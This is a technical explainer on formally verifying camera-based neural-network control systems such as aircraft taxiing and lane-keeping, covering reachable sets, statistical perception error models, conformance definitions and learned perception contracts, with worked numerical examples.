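# Verifying Camera-Based Control Systems with Statistically Validated Models of Perception

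## How a camera-based control loop works and why it is hard to verify

A camera-based control system guides a vehicle using images from a camera. A neural network estimates the vehicle's position from each image, and a controller turns that estimate into a steering or braking command. The vehicle then moves, which changes the next image. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. Lane-keeping assistants in cars already work this way. Research groups have also designed camera-based systems that taxi and land aircraft, and have studied them in flight simulators.

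Formal verification attempts to prove mathematically that such a system stays safe in every situation covered by a stated model. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with simulation and field testing, which work on full-scale systems but give no guarantees about untested runs. Proof methods are fairly mature for controllers that receive the vehicle's position directly, as a few numbers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls the problem "largely open" when a camera supplies the position instead.

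### The loop in four equations

The field's standard example is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a runway or taxiway using a camera on its right wing. Two numbers describe its situation: the sideways distance $p$ from the centre line and the heading error $\theta$, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the line. Together they form the state $x_t = (p_t, \theta_t)$ at time step $t$. Everything else that affects the picture (sunlight, cloud, rain, worn paint, the distance already travelled) goes into an environment variable $e_t$. One turn of the loop is then

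$$z_t = c(x_t, e_t), \qquad \hat{x}_t = n(z_t), \qquad u_t = k(\hat{x}_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t).$$

The camera $c$ produces an image $z_t$, the perception network $n$ computes a state estimate $\hat{x}_t$, the controller $k$ picks an action $u_t$, and the dynamics $f$ give the next state. The perception error is $v_t = \hat{x}_t - x_t$.

The last two equations are easy to write out. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use a steering angle $\phi = -0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}$ and the dynamics

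$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_0\,\Delta t \sin\theta_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{v_0}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi_t,$$

with a taxi speed $v_0$ of 5 m/s and a distance $L$ of 5 m between front and back wheels. The steering law makes physical sense with distances in metres and angles in degrees: an aircraft 5 m off the line and parallel to it steers back at 3.7 degrees.

The first two equations make the loop hard to verify. The network $n$ can be written as a long formula because its weights are known, but the camera $c$ has no such formula. The same position can produce many different images as the light and weather vary, so *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models the camera as a map from each state to a probability distribution over images. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also models the environment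 as an unknown distribution. It treats sensing and perception as black boxes, and only the control part has known equations.

An experiment on TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system, shows how much depends on those two equations. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, simulated over 4,000 runs with random weather, time of day and starting position. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centre line in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the team repeated the failed cases, giving the controller the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time.

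### Reachable sets and sound bounds

Closed-loop verification follows a set of states through the loop together. The reachable set at time $t$ contains every state the system can be in at that time, given the starting states and everything the environment might do. If no reachable set contains an unsafe state (here, one with $p$ beyond the runway edge at 10 m), the system is safe over the period examined.

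Computing the exact set is typically intractable, as Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) note in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler and larger set, often a box, that is guaranteed to contain the exact one. One step of the taxiing loop can be worked out by hand, assuming that the step lasts one second and that the network's error never exceeds 0.5 m in position and 1° in heading.

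| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| True position $p_t$ | 2.0 m | 2.2 m |
| True heading error $\theta_t$ | 1° | 2° |
| Estimated position | 1.5 m | 2.7 m |
| Estimated heading error | 0° | 3° |
| Steering angle $\phi_t$ | −3.32° | −1.11° |
| Next position $p_{t+1}$ | 2.08 m | 2.38 m |
| Next heading error $\theta_{t+1}$ | −2.33° | 0.89° |

The lowest steering angle comes from the two highest estimates: $-0.74 \times 2.7 - 0.44 \times 3 = -3.32$. The lowest next heading comes from the lowest current heading and the lowest steering angle, and the highest next heading comes from the highest values of both. The last two rows are rounded outward so that no reachable state falls outside the box.

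The box is too big because interval arithmetic treats the true heading and the estimate as independent. Its lower edge of −2.33° comes from combining a true heading of 1° with an estimate of 3°, which the assumed error limit rules out. The lowest heading that can occur is about −1.9°, and the highest is about 0.45°. The next step starts from the enlarged box, so the excess accumulates. Verifiers spend most of their effort on limiting this excess. They divide the starting set into small cells, treat several steps as one calculation, or work backward from the unsafe states. Perception error also widens the box. With a perfect network, the same arithmetic gives a heading between −1.51° and 0.08°, a range about half as wide as the original box.

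An over-approximation can prove that a system is safe, but not that it is unsafe. If the box contains no unsafe states, neither does the exact set, so the safety proof holds. If the box does contain unsafe states, the exact set may contain some of them, or they may all lie in the extra space the box adds. Katz and colleagues therefore label such starting states inconclusive.

This kind of calculation covers only a fixed number of steps, but an invariant can prove safety for all time. An invariant is a set of states where, from any state in the set and under any permitted error, the next state is also in the set. If it contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the system can never reach an unsafe state. Sometimes the calculation itself produces an invariant, as when the reachable set that Katz and colleagues computed stopped changing 16 seconds into the run.

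All these bounds are sound, meaning that no possible state lies outside them. A sampled bound, such as the largest deviation in a thousand simulated runs, may be lower than the true maximum by an unknown margin. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, illustrate how wide that margin can be. They allowed every pixel of each image to change by at most 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for the changes that would push the aircraft furthest off course. When they tried 5,000 random changes per image and kept the worst, the aircraft stayed within 5 m of the centre line. When they used a neural network verifier to calculate the worst change under the same limit, the aircraft passed the 10 m edge in 21 steps.

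### Why the usual tools stop at the camera

The worked example assumed an error limit of 0.5 m and 1° without justifying it. A complete proof would derive that limit by running the set of all images that can occur at the current states through the network, but nobody can specify that set. For the taxiing aircraft, that would mean defining all the images in pixel space that look like a runway, as Katz and colleagues put it.

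The size of the images also makes verification difficult. Julian and colleagues took colour frames of 200 by 360 pixels from the simulator, each containing 216,000 numbers. They shrank them to 8 by 16 grey pixels, or 128 numbers, partly to make verification feasible. Katz and colleagues divided the two-dimensional state space into 128 intervals per axis, or 16,384 cells, and checked each cell. Dividing the image space with just two intervals for each of the 128 pixels would produce $2^{128}$ cells, a 39-digit number.

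Most research on verifying image networks has avoided both problems by checking a narrower property called local robustness, which means that for a given image, the output changes by no more than $\varepsilon$ when no pixel changes by more than $\delta$. This property suits the study of adversarial attacks, where somebody deliberately alters pixels, but it is a poor fit for ordinary changes of scene. A slight turn of the camera can alter every pixel, as Estornell and colleagues note. A shadow or a patch of glare changes some pixels greatly, and a $\delta$ large enough to turn white paint nearly black allows almost every possible image, including those without a runway. With a small $\delta$, the allowed images include faint speckle patterns that no camera would record but exclude the shadow. Even where local robustness holds, it applies to a single image, so it reveals little about the effect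 of moderate errors that follow one another in the same direction for twenty seconds.

Fremont and colleagues traced TaxiNet's failures to ordinary conditions. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. The aircraft veered off at a crossing where a second runway hid the painted markings. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moving through the image made the network's performance fluctuate, and the fluctuations vanished when the team turned off shadows in the simulator. Tyre marks, which papers on the subject often list as a hazard, had a negligible effect on this network. Engineers' intuition about which disturbances matter is therefore a doubtful basis for choosing what to verify.

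### Exact geometric camera models

For some scenes, $c$ does have a formula. The pinhole model, standard in computer vision, gives the position of each visible point in the image by projecting it in a straight line through the lens. If the scene consists of a few shapes of known size and position, the model gives the whole image, and the proof needs no statistics.

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) models the camera as a neural network for an aircraft approaching a runway drawn as two line segments. The aircraft's position is first re-expressed as the image positions of the ends of the runway lines, so the camera model doesn't have to perform the divisions used in perspective projection. A pixel is then on if a projected line crosses one of its four edges, which a small neural network with hand-set weights can test. Joining this network to the landing controller gives a single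 network that takes the re-expressed position, rather than an image, and outputs a command. An existing verifier can analyse this combined network. The camera model needs 68 artificial neurons per pixel for each line. With images of 16 by 16 black-and-white pixels, the verifier took 76 seconds on average for each region of the state space, so checking all 4,096 regions in the grid would take about three and a half days. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that the model omits image noise and that the computation grows with the number of pixels.

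Later work relaxes some of these limits but has others. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) train networks to estimate camera position and orientation with a certified bound on the error, which the worked example lacked. The certificate requires a flat target of known shape, such as a stop sign or a runway marking, in full view. The image must be binary and differ from the ideal one by no more than a set number of pixels, and positions that produce the same image must lie close together. Estornell and colleagues treat each moving object as a cut-out that shifts or rotates with the state, and handle colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Their examples are simulated exercises such as balancing a pole, where the scene separates cleanly into objects.

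*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest towards realistic scenery. It starts from a three-dimensional reconstruction made of hundreds of thousands of coloured blobs and computes lower and upper bounds on each pixel's colour over a range of camera positions. The bounds are sound but loose. In one airport scene, the average gap between them was 0.64 out of a possible 1.73, while random sampling of camera positions found a gap of 0.07. Run times for a single range of positions went from about two minutes to more than two hours, and a closed-loop proof needs many ranges. The bounds also apply only to the reconstructed scene, so they don't account for a puddle that appeared afterwards.

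Geometric methods work well in scenes with standardized painted markings. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), they struggle in unstructured surroundings, and in complicated real scenes an exact mapping from state to image often does not exist.

### Measuring the error and proving the rest

The alternative is to stop deriving the perception error and measure it. In its simplest form, the plan replaces the first two equations of the loop by one:

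$$\hat{x}_t = x_t + v_t, \qquad v_t \in V(x_t).$$

Here $V(x_t)$ is the set of errors that the model permits at state $x_t$. The limits of 0.5 m and 1° in the worked example are a perception model of this kind. The model removes the 216,000-dimensional image from the analysis, leaving a loop with two state variables and a bounded disturbance, which control engineers have known how to analyse for decades. Mitra and colleagues divide the work into two obligations, conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the real camera and network behave as the perception model permits, and the evidence for it comes from labelled images or recorded runs. Correctness means that the loop is safe for everything the model permits, and it is established by proof.

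Some methods replace the camera and the network with a set of permitted estimates for each state, an error bound computed from ranked measurements, or a table of error probabilities. Others replace only the camera, with a learned image generator, and keep the network in the loop. The safety argument relies on data in every case, and the resulting claim includes two numbers that are easy to confuse.

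Suppose an aircraft leaves the runway in 10% of runs or more. The chance that 66 independent test runs all go well is then at most $0.9^{66}$, or just under one in a thousand. After 66 clean runs, an engineer may therefore claim with 99.9% confidence that the probability of failure is below 10%. The probability applies to the next run, while the confidence applies to the test that produced the claim. The remaining 0.1% is the risk that the test runs were unusually lucky and the claim is false.

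Other questions need more runs. In *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for sampling-based verification, the taxiing aircraft starts 5 m off the line with random noise on every pixel, and the goal is to estimate how close to the line it is after 100 m. Estimating the whole distribution of final positions to within 0.1, at the same 99.9% confidence, takes 381 runs. This number follows from a standard inequality, $N \geq \ln(2/\beta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$, with accuracy $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and permitted risk $\beta = 0.001$. The number of runs grows much faster with accuracy than with confidence. Lowering the risk to one in a million raises it to 726, while tightening the accuracy to 0.01 at the original risk raises it to 38,005.

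These counts assume independent samples, which means that the result of one run carries no information about the result of another once the test conditions are fixed. Successive video frames are far from independent. A 16-second taxi run at 20 frames per second yields 320 images with the same sun and clouds and nearly the same view, so if the network's estimate is wrong for one image, it is probably wrong for the neighbouring ones too. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, therefore treat each whole trajectory as one sample, with a fresh random starting state for each, so the 320 images would count as a single sample.

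## When a simplified perception model can replace the camera and the network

A proof about the simplified loop applies to the real vehicle only if conformance holds. Researchers have defined conformance for estimates, probabilities and images, and what can be proved depends on which definition is satisfied.

### Three definitions of conformance

Set conformance applies to the estimates themselves. A perception model $M$ gives each state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of permitted estimates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require that

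$$n(c(x,e)) \in M(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in W \text{ and all } e \in E,$$

where $W$ is a region of the state space and $E$ is a stated range of environments. In their study of a simulated landing aircraft, $E$ covered the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. For the taxiing aircraft with an error limit of 0.5 m, $M$ permits position estimates from 1.6 m to 2.6 m when the true position is 2.1 m. The set can also vary in size from state to state or sit off-centre. That flexibility matters because vision errors can be strongly biased and depend on the state, as Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*.

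If set conformance holds and the simplified loop has no unsafe trajectory, the real loop has none either, provided it starts in the same states and the environment stays within $E$.

A controller in operation has only the estimate, so Sun and colleagues also use the same relation in reverse to compute, for each estimate, a set that contains the true state with high probability. Under the 0.5 m limit, an estimate of 2.7 m puts the aircraft between 2.2 m and 3.2 m from the line. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) have the controller act on the riskiest state in that set. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios where the original system had violated safety, this prevented the violation in 33. They suggest that the other 12 failed because their learned model did not fully conform.

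Distributional conformance accounts for how likely each misreading is, whereas set conformance treats a routine misreading and a one-in-a-million one alike. At each state $x$, the varying environment produces some probability distribution $P_x$ over estimates, and the model supplies a set $\mathcal{P}(x)$ of distributions that must contain $P_x$. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* requires the true distribution over whole trajectories to be one of those the model allows. The real probability of safety is then at least the lowest probability of safety under any allowed distribution. Suppose the model puts the chance of missing an obstacle between 1% and 3% per image, and the vehicle takes two independent images. The chance of missing the obstacle in both is at most 0.09%. This limits how often the system fails, whereas set conformance can rule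 failure out. It also requires an assumption about how errors at successive steps are related, since glare that spoils one frame often spoils the next.

Image conformance applies one stage earlier. A generator $g$ takes the state and some hidden variables $z$, such as the lighting, and produces an image. The condition is that every real image lies in the generator's range:

$$c(x,e) \in g(x,Z) = \{\, g(x,z) : z \in Z \,\}.$$

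Applying the network to both sides gives $n(c(x,e)) \in n(g(x,Z))$, so the model $M(x) = n(g(x,Z))$ satisfies set conformance and the same safety conclusion follows. Akinwande and colleagues let $z$ take any value in $Z$ at each step, which covers both steady and changing light. The condition doesn't involve the network, so a conforming generator would still conform after engineers retrained the network.

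Real cameras almost never meet this condition exactly. With two hidden variables and 128 pixels, the images a generator can produce at one state form at most a two-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, and even slight pixel noise moves a real image off it. Akinwande and colleagues found some pixel error on held-out frames with every generator they tested, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee links the generator to the camera. Set conformance would be enough for the safety argument. It requires every real image to have a generated counterpart that produces the same network output, and it can hold even when the pixels differ.

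Even set conformance is stricter than safety requires. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) compares the system's outputs directly and requires the model's reachable set to contain the real system's at every time step of every test case. It calls this condition necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. But nobody can compute the reachable set of a physical vehicle, so the method approximates it with measurements from actual runs. By contrast, engineers can check perception estimates against labelled still images before the vehicle has ever driven itself.

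### The substitution argument

Let $R_0$ be the set of starting states. The simplified loop's reachable sets are

$$R_{t+1} = \{\, f(x, k(y)) : x \in R_t,\ y \in M(x) \,\}.$$

If $M$ conforms on a region $W$ that contains $R_0, \dots, R_{T-1}$, then every real trajectory satisfies $x_t \in R_t$ for each $t$ up to $T$. The proof is by induction on $t$.

1. At time 0 the claim holds because the real run starts in $R_0$.
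2. Suppose that $x_t \in R_t$ at some later time. Since $R_t$ lies inside $W$, conformance applies at $x_t$, and the real estimate $\hat{x}_t$ belongs to $M(x_t)$ whatever the environment does within $E$.
3. The next real state is $f(x_t, k(\hat{x}_t))$. It results from a state in $R_t$ and an estimate in $M(x_t)$, so it belongs to $R_{t+1}$.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 carries the claim forward to time $T$.

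The real states also lie inside the over-approximations that a verifier computes, so a safety proof based on those covers the real run.

Li and colleagues prove a version in which $W$ must contain every state the real system can reach. They note that this looks circular, because the proof is supposed to find the reachable states, and answer that $W$ can be a crude overestimate of them. The version above avoids the circularity because the verifier only has to confirm that the sets it computes stay within $W$. Miao and colleagues extend the argument to all time by defining conformance on an invariant of the simplified loop. If $M$ conforms everywhere in the invariant, the real system never leaves it.

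Step 2 of the argument requires conformance at every time step, so a single failure breaks the argument. Suppose the taxiing aircraft is 2.1 m from the line with a heading error of 1.5°, and glare makes the network estimate the distance as 8 m. The steering law gives −6.58°, and one second later the heading is about −5.1°. The reachable set calculated for the same situation ended at −2.33°, so the aircraft is now outside it and step 2 no longer applies, even if every later estimate is perfect. The aircraft may well steer back safely, but this proof doesn't show it. If the invariant has enough margin that the state is still inside it after the bad estimate, the argument can start again from there.

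### Errors that an average hides

Developers often judge a network by its average accuracy on test images. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives an example where the average error is zero but the system still goes out of control.

The state is a number $x$ with dynamics $x_{k+1} = a x_k + u_k$ and $|a| > 1$, so any deviation grows unless the controller corrects it. Perception is exact inside an interval except at one point, where the estimate is 0. The estimate is also 0 at the edges of the interval and beyond. In a numerical example, $a = 1.5$, the interval runs from −10 to 10, the flaw is at $x = 4$, and the controller computes $u$ by subtracting the estimate from half the target position.

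| Step | Target | Position with exact perception | Position with the flaw | Estimate with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 0 |

At step 1 the system is exactly at the flaw. The controller receives an estimate of 0 and leaves out a correction of 4 units, so the system lands on the edge of the interval. Perception fails completely there, and the position grows by half at every further step, although the starting point and all the targets were inside the interval.

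A single point has no length, so test positions chosen at random from the interval will miss $x = 4$ with probability 1, no matter how many there are. The measured conformance rate will then be 100%, but set conformance still fails because it must hold at every state, including $x = 4$.

The example is contrived because its targets steer the system exactly onto the flaw. A real network is more likely to err over a small region than at a single point, but a small region could do the same damage while adding very little to the average error. Feedback can also bring the system into that region more often than a random test would. A vehicle holding a course spends most of its time in a tiny part of its state space, so if the flaw is there, the vehicle will encounter it repeatedly.

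Dean and Recht also produced such failures in a driving and flight simulator. They trained a simple estimator on images from a drone circling at radii of 35 to 45 m with its camera facing straight down. The drone then followed a 38 by 40 m ellipse without trouble. On a 32 by 40 m ellipse, it entered an area with few training images, the errors grew, and it left the region the images covered. It briefly regained a good estimate but did not recover.

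They conclude that control needs an error bound at every point, and they prove one for an estimator that averages the positions of similar training images. The bound holds only if each position produces a distinct image and images change continuously with position. It also requires a lot of data. With $p$ measured coordinates and $T$ training images, the upper bound on lost performance shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(p+4)}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many images for two coordinates and 1,024 times as many for six.

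### Keeping the vehicle near its training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues had worked out conditions that rule out that example a year earlier, in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019). They assume that the perception error changes gradually from one state to the next, which bounds the error near the training data. They then design the controller to keep the vehicle near that data.

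Each half depends on the other. The error is small only if the vehicle stays close, and the vehicle stays close only if the error is small. Let $D$ be the vehicle's greatest distance from the training data during a run and $\varepsilon$ the greatest perception error. Then

$$\varepsilon \le \varepsilon_0 + S D, \qquad D \le d + G \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest error on the training images. The slope $S$ limits how fast the error can change with distance from a training point, and it has to hold out to some radius $r$. The planned deviation $d$ is how far the vehicle would stray from the training data even with perfect perception. The gain $G$ is a property of the controller: the furthest that errors of size 1 can push the vehicle off its path. Substituting one inequality into the other gives, when $SG < 1$,

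$$D \le \frac{d + G\varepsilon_0}{1 - SG}, \qquad \varepsilon \le \frac{\varepsilon_0 + S d}{1 - SG}.$$

(The printed theorem has $d$ in place of $Sd$ in the error bound, but the steps of its proof lead to $Sd$.) The slope limit is valid only within the radius $r$, so $D$ must not exceed $r$. Rearranging that requirement gives the theorem's main condition:

$$G \le \frac{1 - d/r}{S + \varepsilon_0/r}.$$

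Suppose that the training error is 0.1 m, the error changes by at most 0.2 m per metre out to a radius of 2 m, and the planned deviation is 0.5 m. For the guarantee to hold, the gain must be 3 or less. With a gain of 2, the vehicle stays within 1.17 m of the training data and the error stays below 0.34 m. With a gain of 4, the formula for $D$ gives 4.5 m, which is outside the 2 m radius where the slope limit holds, so there is no guarantee.

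The two inequalities can be used together without circular reasoning because the vehicle's position at each step depends only on errors at earlier steps. The substitution argument relies on the same time order. If the earlier errors were within the bound, the vehicle is still close enough for the next error to be within it too.

The theorem also requires the dynamics to be linear and known, and the controller to be a linear function of past estimates. The camera must produce the same image whenever the vehicle is in the same state, although Dean and colleagues say that many of their results extend to noise with a bounded effect on the estimate. Even this extension does not cover changes in weather or light that alter the error by an unknown amount.

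The slope limit $S$ is the hardest condition to verify. The flaw in the 2020 example violates it because the error jumps from 0 to 4 over no distance. Dean and colleagues propose to estimate $S$ by sampling densely around each training point, taking the steepest slope observed and adding a safety margin. The margin depends on a second smoothness constant that also has to be assumed. The method also needs many samples. A spacing of 0.1 over a radius of 2 takes about 400 samples per training point for a two-dimensional state and 160,000 for a four-dimensional one. The sampling could still miss a steep error narrower than the spacing, so the data support the smoothness assumption but don't prove it.

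In simulated driving, controllers designed with the gain condition kept the vehicle near the training data, while standard controllers designed without it drove the vehicle away from the data until perception failed. For some systems the condition cannot be relaxed. Dean and colleagues describe a class of loops in which, once the permitted gain reaches $1/S$, some smooth error function with slope $S$ stops the system from settling at its target.

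### From images to trajectories

The substitution argument requires every image in a run to conform, but most data on perception are rates per image. Suppose 99% of images conform and a run has 100 steps. If failures are independent, the whole run conforms with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

Without independence, the rate per image gives very little information about the run. By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the chances at each step. Here the sum is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$, so the bound guarantees only that the probability of a conforming run is at least zero. No better guarantee is possible from the rate alone, because the same 1% of bad images can be distributed across runs in very different ways.

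| How the bad images fall | Runs that conform throughout |
|---|---|
| All in the same 1% of runs | 99% |
| Independently | 37% |
| Exactly one in each run | 0% |

The union bound becomes useful at much lower failure rates. It guarantees that 99% of 100-step runs conform if 99.99% of images do. Assuming independence would lower that requirement by only about 0.00005 percentage points. For a taxi run of 320 images, the requirement is about 99.997%.

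The rate also has to describe the images that the vehicle encounters in operation. In the landing study by Li and colleagues, 92.4% of estimates conformed when the team sampled states and lighting across the whole range, compared with 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates from 30 simulated landings. The rate was higher in the landings, but a controller that steers towards difficult views could make it lower.

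Even a 98.6% conformance rate is far too low to justify replacing the camera and network with the simplified model. About 14 estimates per landing would still fail to conform, and if failures were independent, fewer than one landing in a million would conform throughout. Yet only one of the team's 30 simulated landings left the computed reachable sets, and all 30 met the safety requirement. One likely reason is that the sets allow for the worst permitted error at every step, which leaves room for an occasional larger one. The failures may also have been concentrated in a few landings. The simulations provide evidence of safety beyond what the proof establishes.

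Testing whole runs avoids having to convert a guarantee about single images into one about runs. To show with 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of 100-step runs conform, an engineer needs 688 independent runs without a single non-conforming estimate, or 68,800 images in all. Testing single images and applying the union bound takes about as many, 69,075, all conforming and independent of one another. The test on whole runs needs no assumption about how errors within a run are related.

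## Perception contracts: error limits learned from images and fitted to a safety proof

A perception contract replaces the assumed error limits of the taxiing example with limits that come from labelled images and from the controller's own tolerance for error. It is a set-valued perception model $M$ that has to meet two demands. One is set conformance. The other is correctness, which here means that the loop keeps an invariant $I$ when the controller acts on any estimate that the contract permits,

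$$f(x, k(y)) \in I \quad \text{for all } x \in I \text{ and all } y \in M(x).$$

If both hold and $I$ contains no unsafe states, the substitution argument shows that the real vehicle never leaves $I$.

A looser contract is easier to conform to, but it makes correctness harder to prove. If a contract permits every estimate, conformance is automatic, but no proof is possible because the controller might receive anything. Correctness is easiest to prove when the contract permits only the true state, but then almost every image produces an estimate that violates it.

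The room between these extremes depends on where the vehicle is. For example, a small electric car keeps to its lane at $v = 2.8$ m/s with the steering rule $\phi = -\hat\theta - \arctan(0.45\,\hat p / v)$, where distances and angles to the left are positive. When the car is 1 m left of the lane's centre and parallel to it, perfect perception makes it steer 9.1° to the right. Suppose the proof requires that this ideal steering angle never grows in magnitude from one step to the next. An estimate then meets the requirement only if it makes the car steer right or straight ahead. If the heading estimate is exact, the network can place the car up to a metre too close to the lane's centre and still meet the requirement. When the car is centred and aligned, the ideal angle is zero, so any error that turns the wheels breaks the requirement.

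### A centre from the images, a radius from the controller

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, resolve the conflict in favour of correctness. They simulate this car on roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn, and use a network called LaneNet to find the lane markings in images of 512 by 256 pixels. They build the contract in four steps.

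1. They divide the states, up to 1.2 m from the centre and 15° of heading, into 40, 80 or 160 rectangular cells.
2. In each cell they run the network on at least 300 labelled images and fit a linear function from the true values to the estimates by regression. This function gives the centre of the permitted set, so a steady bias in the network moves the set instead of enlarging it.
3. An optimisation program searches all the states in the cell for the harmful estimate closest to the centre, meaning the closest one that would make the controller break the requirement. The permitted set is a ball around the centre with a radius just below that distance.
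4. They insert the contract into the C code of the controller and the vehicle model. A program verifier called CBMC then checks that the requirement still holds for the code, which can differ in detail from the formulas.

The radius does not depend on the network's errors, so correctness holds by construction, and how often the network conforms must be measured. Hsieh and colleagues drew test images uniformly from each cell and measured the share of estimates inside the ball. On the finest grid, this share was above 90% in several cells. It was higher in smaller cells because a linear function fits them more closely and because the radius does not have to allow for a worst case elsewhere in a large cell. Testing only on two-lane roads also raised the share.

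A band of cells scored close to zero, but the network did not cause this. In these cells the car is off-centre but already heading back, so the two terms of the steering rule nearly cancel. When the car is 1 m to the left and heading 9.1° to the right, the ideal steering angle is zero. One step of 0.1 s later it is 0.4°, even with perfect perception, so the requirement fails whatever the network outputs. Hsieh and colleagues trace the band to the requirement and suggest looking for a better invariant. They found much the same pattern with a farm robot that drives between rows of maize or tobacco.

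The ball is also needlessly restrictive, because it treats an error of one metre as equal to an error of one radian (57°). For the car that is 1 m off-centre and parallel to the lane, the closest harmful estimate is at a distance of 0.16 and combines a small position error with a heading error of about 9°. A ball around the true values therefore permits position errors of only 16 cm, although an error of a metre towards the line would do no harm.

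### Contracts in the form of decision trees

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, replace the ball with a logical formula that relates the true state to the estimate. Their algorithm needs a controller that is provably safe with perfect perception, the invariant used in that proof, and a set of labelled images. It first checks each image's estimate against the invariant and marks it as acceptable or harmful. A learner then builds a decision tree that separates the two kinds without error, using limits on sums and differences of the true and estimated values. The optimisation solver Gurobi searches for a counterexample, which is a pair of true state and estimate that the tree permits but that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the algorithm adds the pair to the data as harmful and the learner builds a new tree. When the solver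 finds none, the tree becomes the contract, which covers every acceptable training image, including those outside any ball.

For the lane-keeping car, the invariant uses the tracking error $V = \sqrt{p^2 + \theta^2}$, in metres and radians, and requires that

$$V_{t+1} \le \max(V_t, \rho).$$

With $\rho = 0$, the error must never grow. The car can't meet this requirement near the centre line, because a slight misreading can make it appear to be on the other side of the line, and it then steers away from the centre. With $\rho = 1$, the car can wander as long as $V$ stays below 1. This weakens the proof only slightly, because the car starts at most 1.2 m and 15° off, so $V$ never exceeds 1.23, and the edge of the lane is 2 m from the centre.

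The training data were 24,144 image estimates for the car in 40 regions of the state space and 7,733 for the crop-row robot in 25 regions. The learner used either the two errors (position and heading) or all four true and estimated values. The table gives the number of regions in which the algorithm found a contract.

| System | Values used | Regions with only acceptable images | Regions with some harmful images |
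|---|---|---|---|
| Car, $\rho = 0$ | Two errors | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 |
| Car, $\rho = 0$ | All four | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 |
| Car, $\rho = 1$ | Two errors | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Car, $\rho = 1$ | All four | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Car, $\rho = 1$, any speed from 2.5 to 3 m/s | Two errors | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Car, $\rho = 1$, any speed from 2.5 to 3 m/s | All four | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Crop-row robot | Two errors | 14 of 14 | 4 of 11 |
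| Crop-row robot | All four | 14 of 14 | 11 of 11 |

Astorga and colleagues accepted some of these contracts without strictly proving them safe, as they acknowledge. In those cases, Gurobi returned only false counterexamples, pairs that the tree had already excluded, because of rounding and approximated trigonometry.

They tested the contracts on new images from 800 simulated 20-second drives with the car and 400 simulated 10-second runs with the robot. With $\rho = 1$, the car's contracts classified 99.9% of estimates correctly in the regions without harmful training images, and 80% to 89% in the others. The robot's contracts classified 100% correctly in the first kind of region and 83% to 99.5% in the second. A harmful estimate that the contract rejects counts as correct, so these figures are not conformance rates.

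The same team compared the trees with the ball-shaped contracts in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, where Hsieh, Li and colleagues present a later version of the 2021 method. In regions with some harmful images, the balls covered on average 51% of the acceptable training estimates, and none in the worst region. The trees covered all of them but took about 95 seconds per region, compared with 5 for the balls.

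One of the learned contracts shows where the extra coverage comes from. It applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and heading back towards it at 6° to 9°. Let $a = p - \hat p$ be the distance by which the network places the car too close to the line, and $b = \theta - \hat\theta$ the angle by which it exaggerates the turn back. The contract permits an estimate if

- $a + b < 0.163$ and $b < 0.132$, or
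- $0.163 \le a + b < 0.415$ and $p + \theta + \hat\theta \ge 0.859$.

There is no lower limit on $a$. If the network places the car too far from the line, the car steers back harder, which is still the right direction. The second condition allows a larger error when the car is further from the line. With an exact heading estimate of −0.13 radians (7.4° towards the line), the contract lets the network place the car 0.3 m too close when it is 1.2 m out, but not when it is 1 m out. A ball can express neither feature. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand, even from the same images.

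### Shrinking the environment until the proof holds

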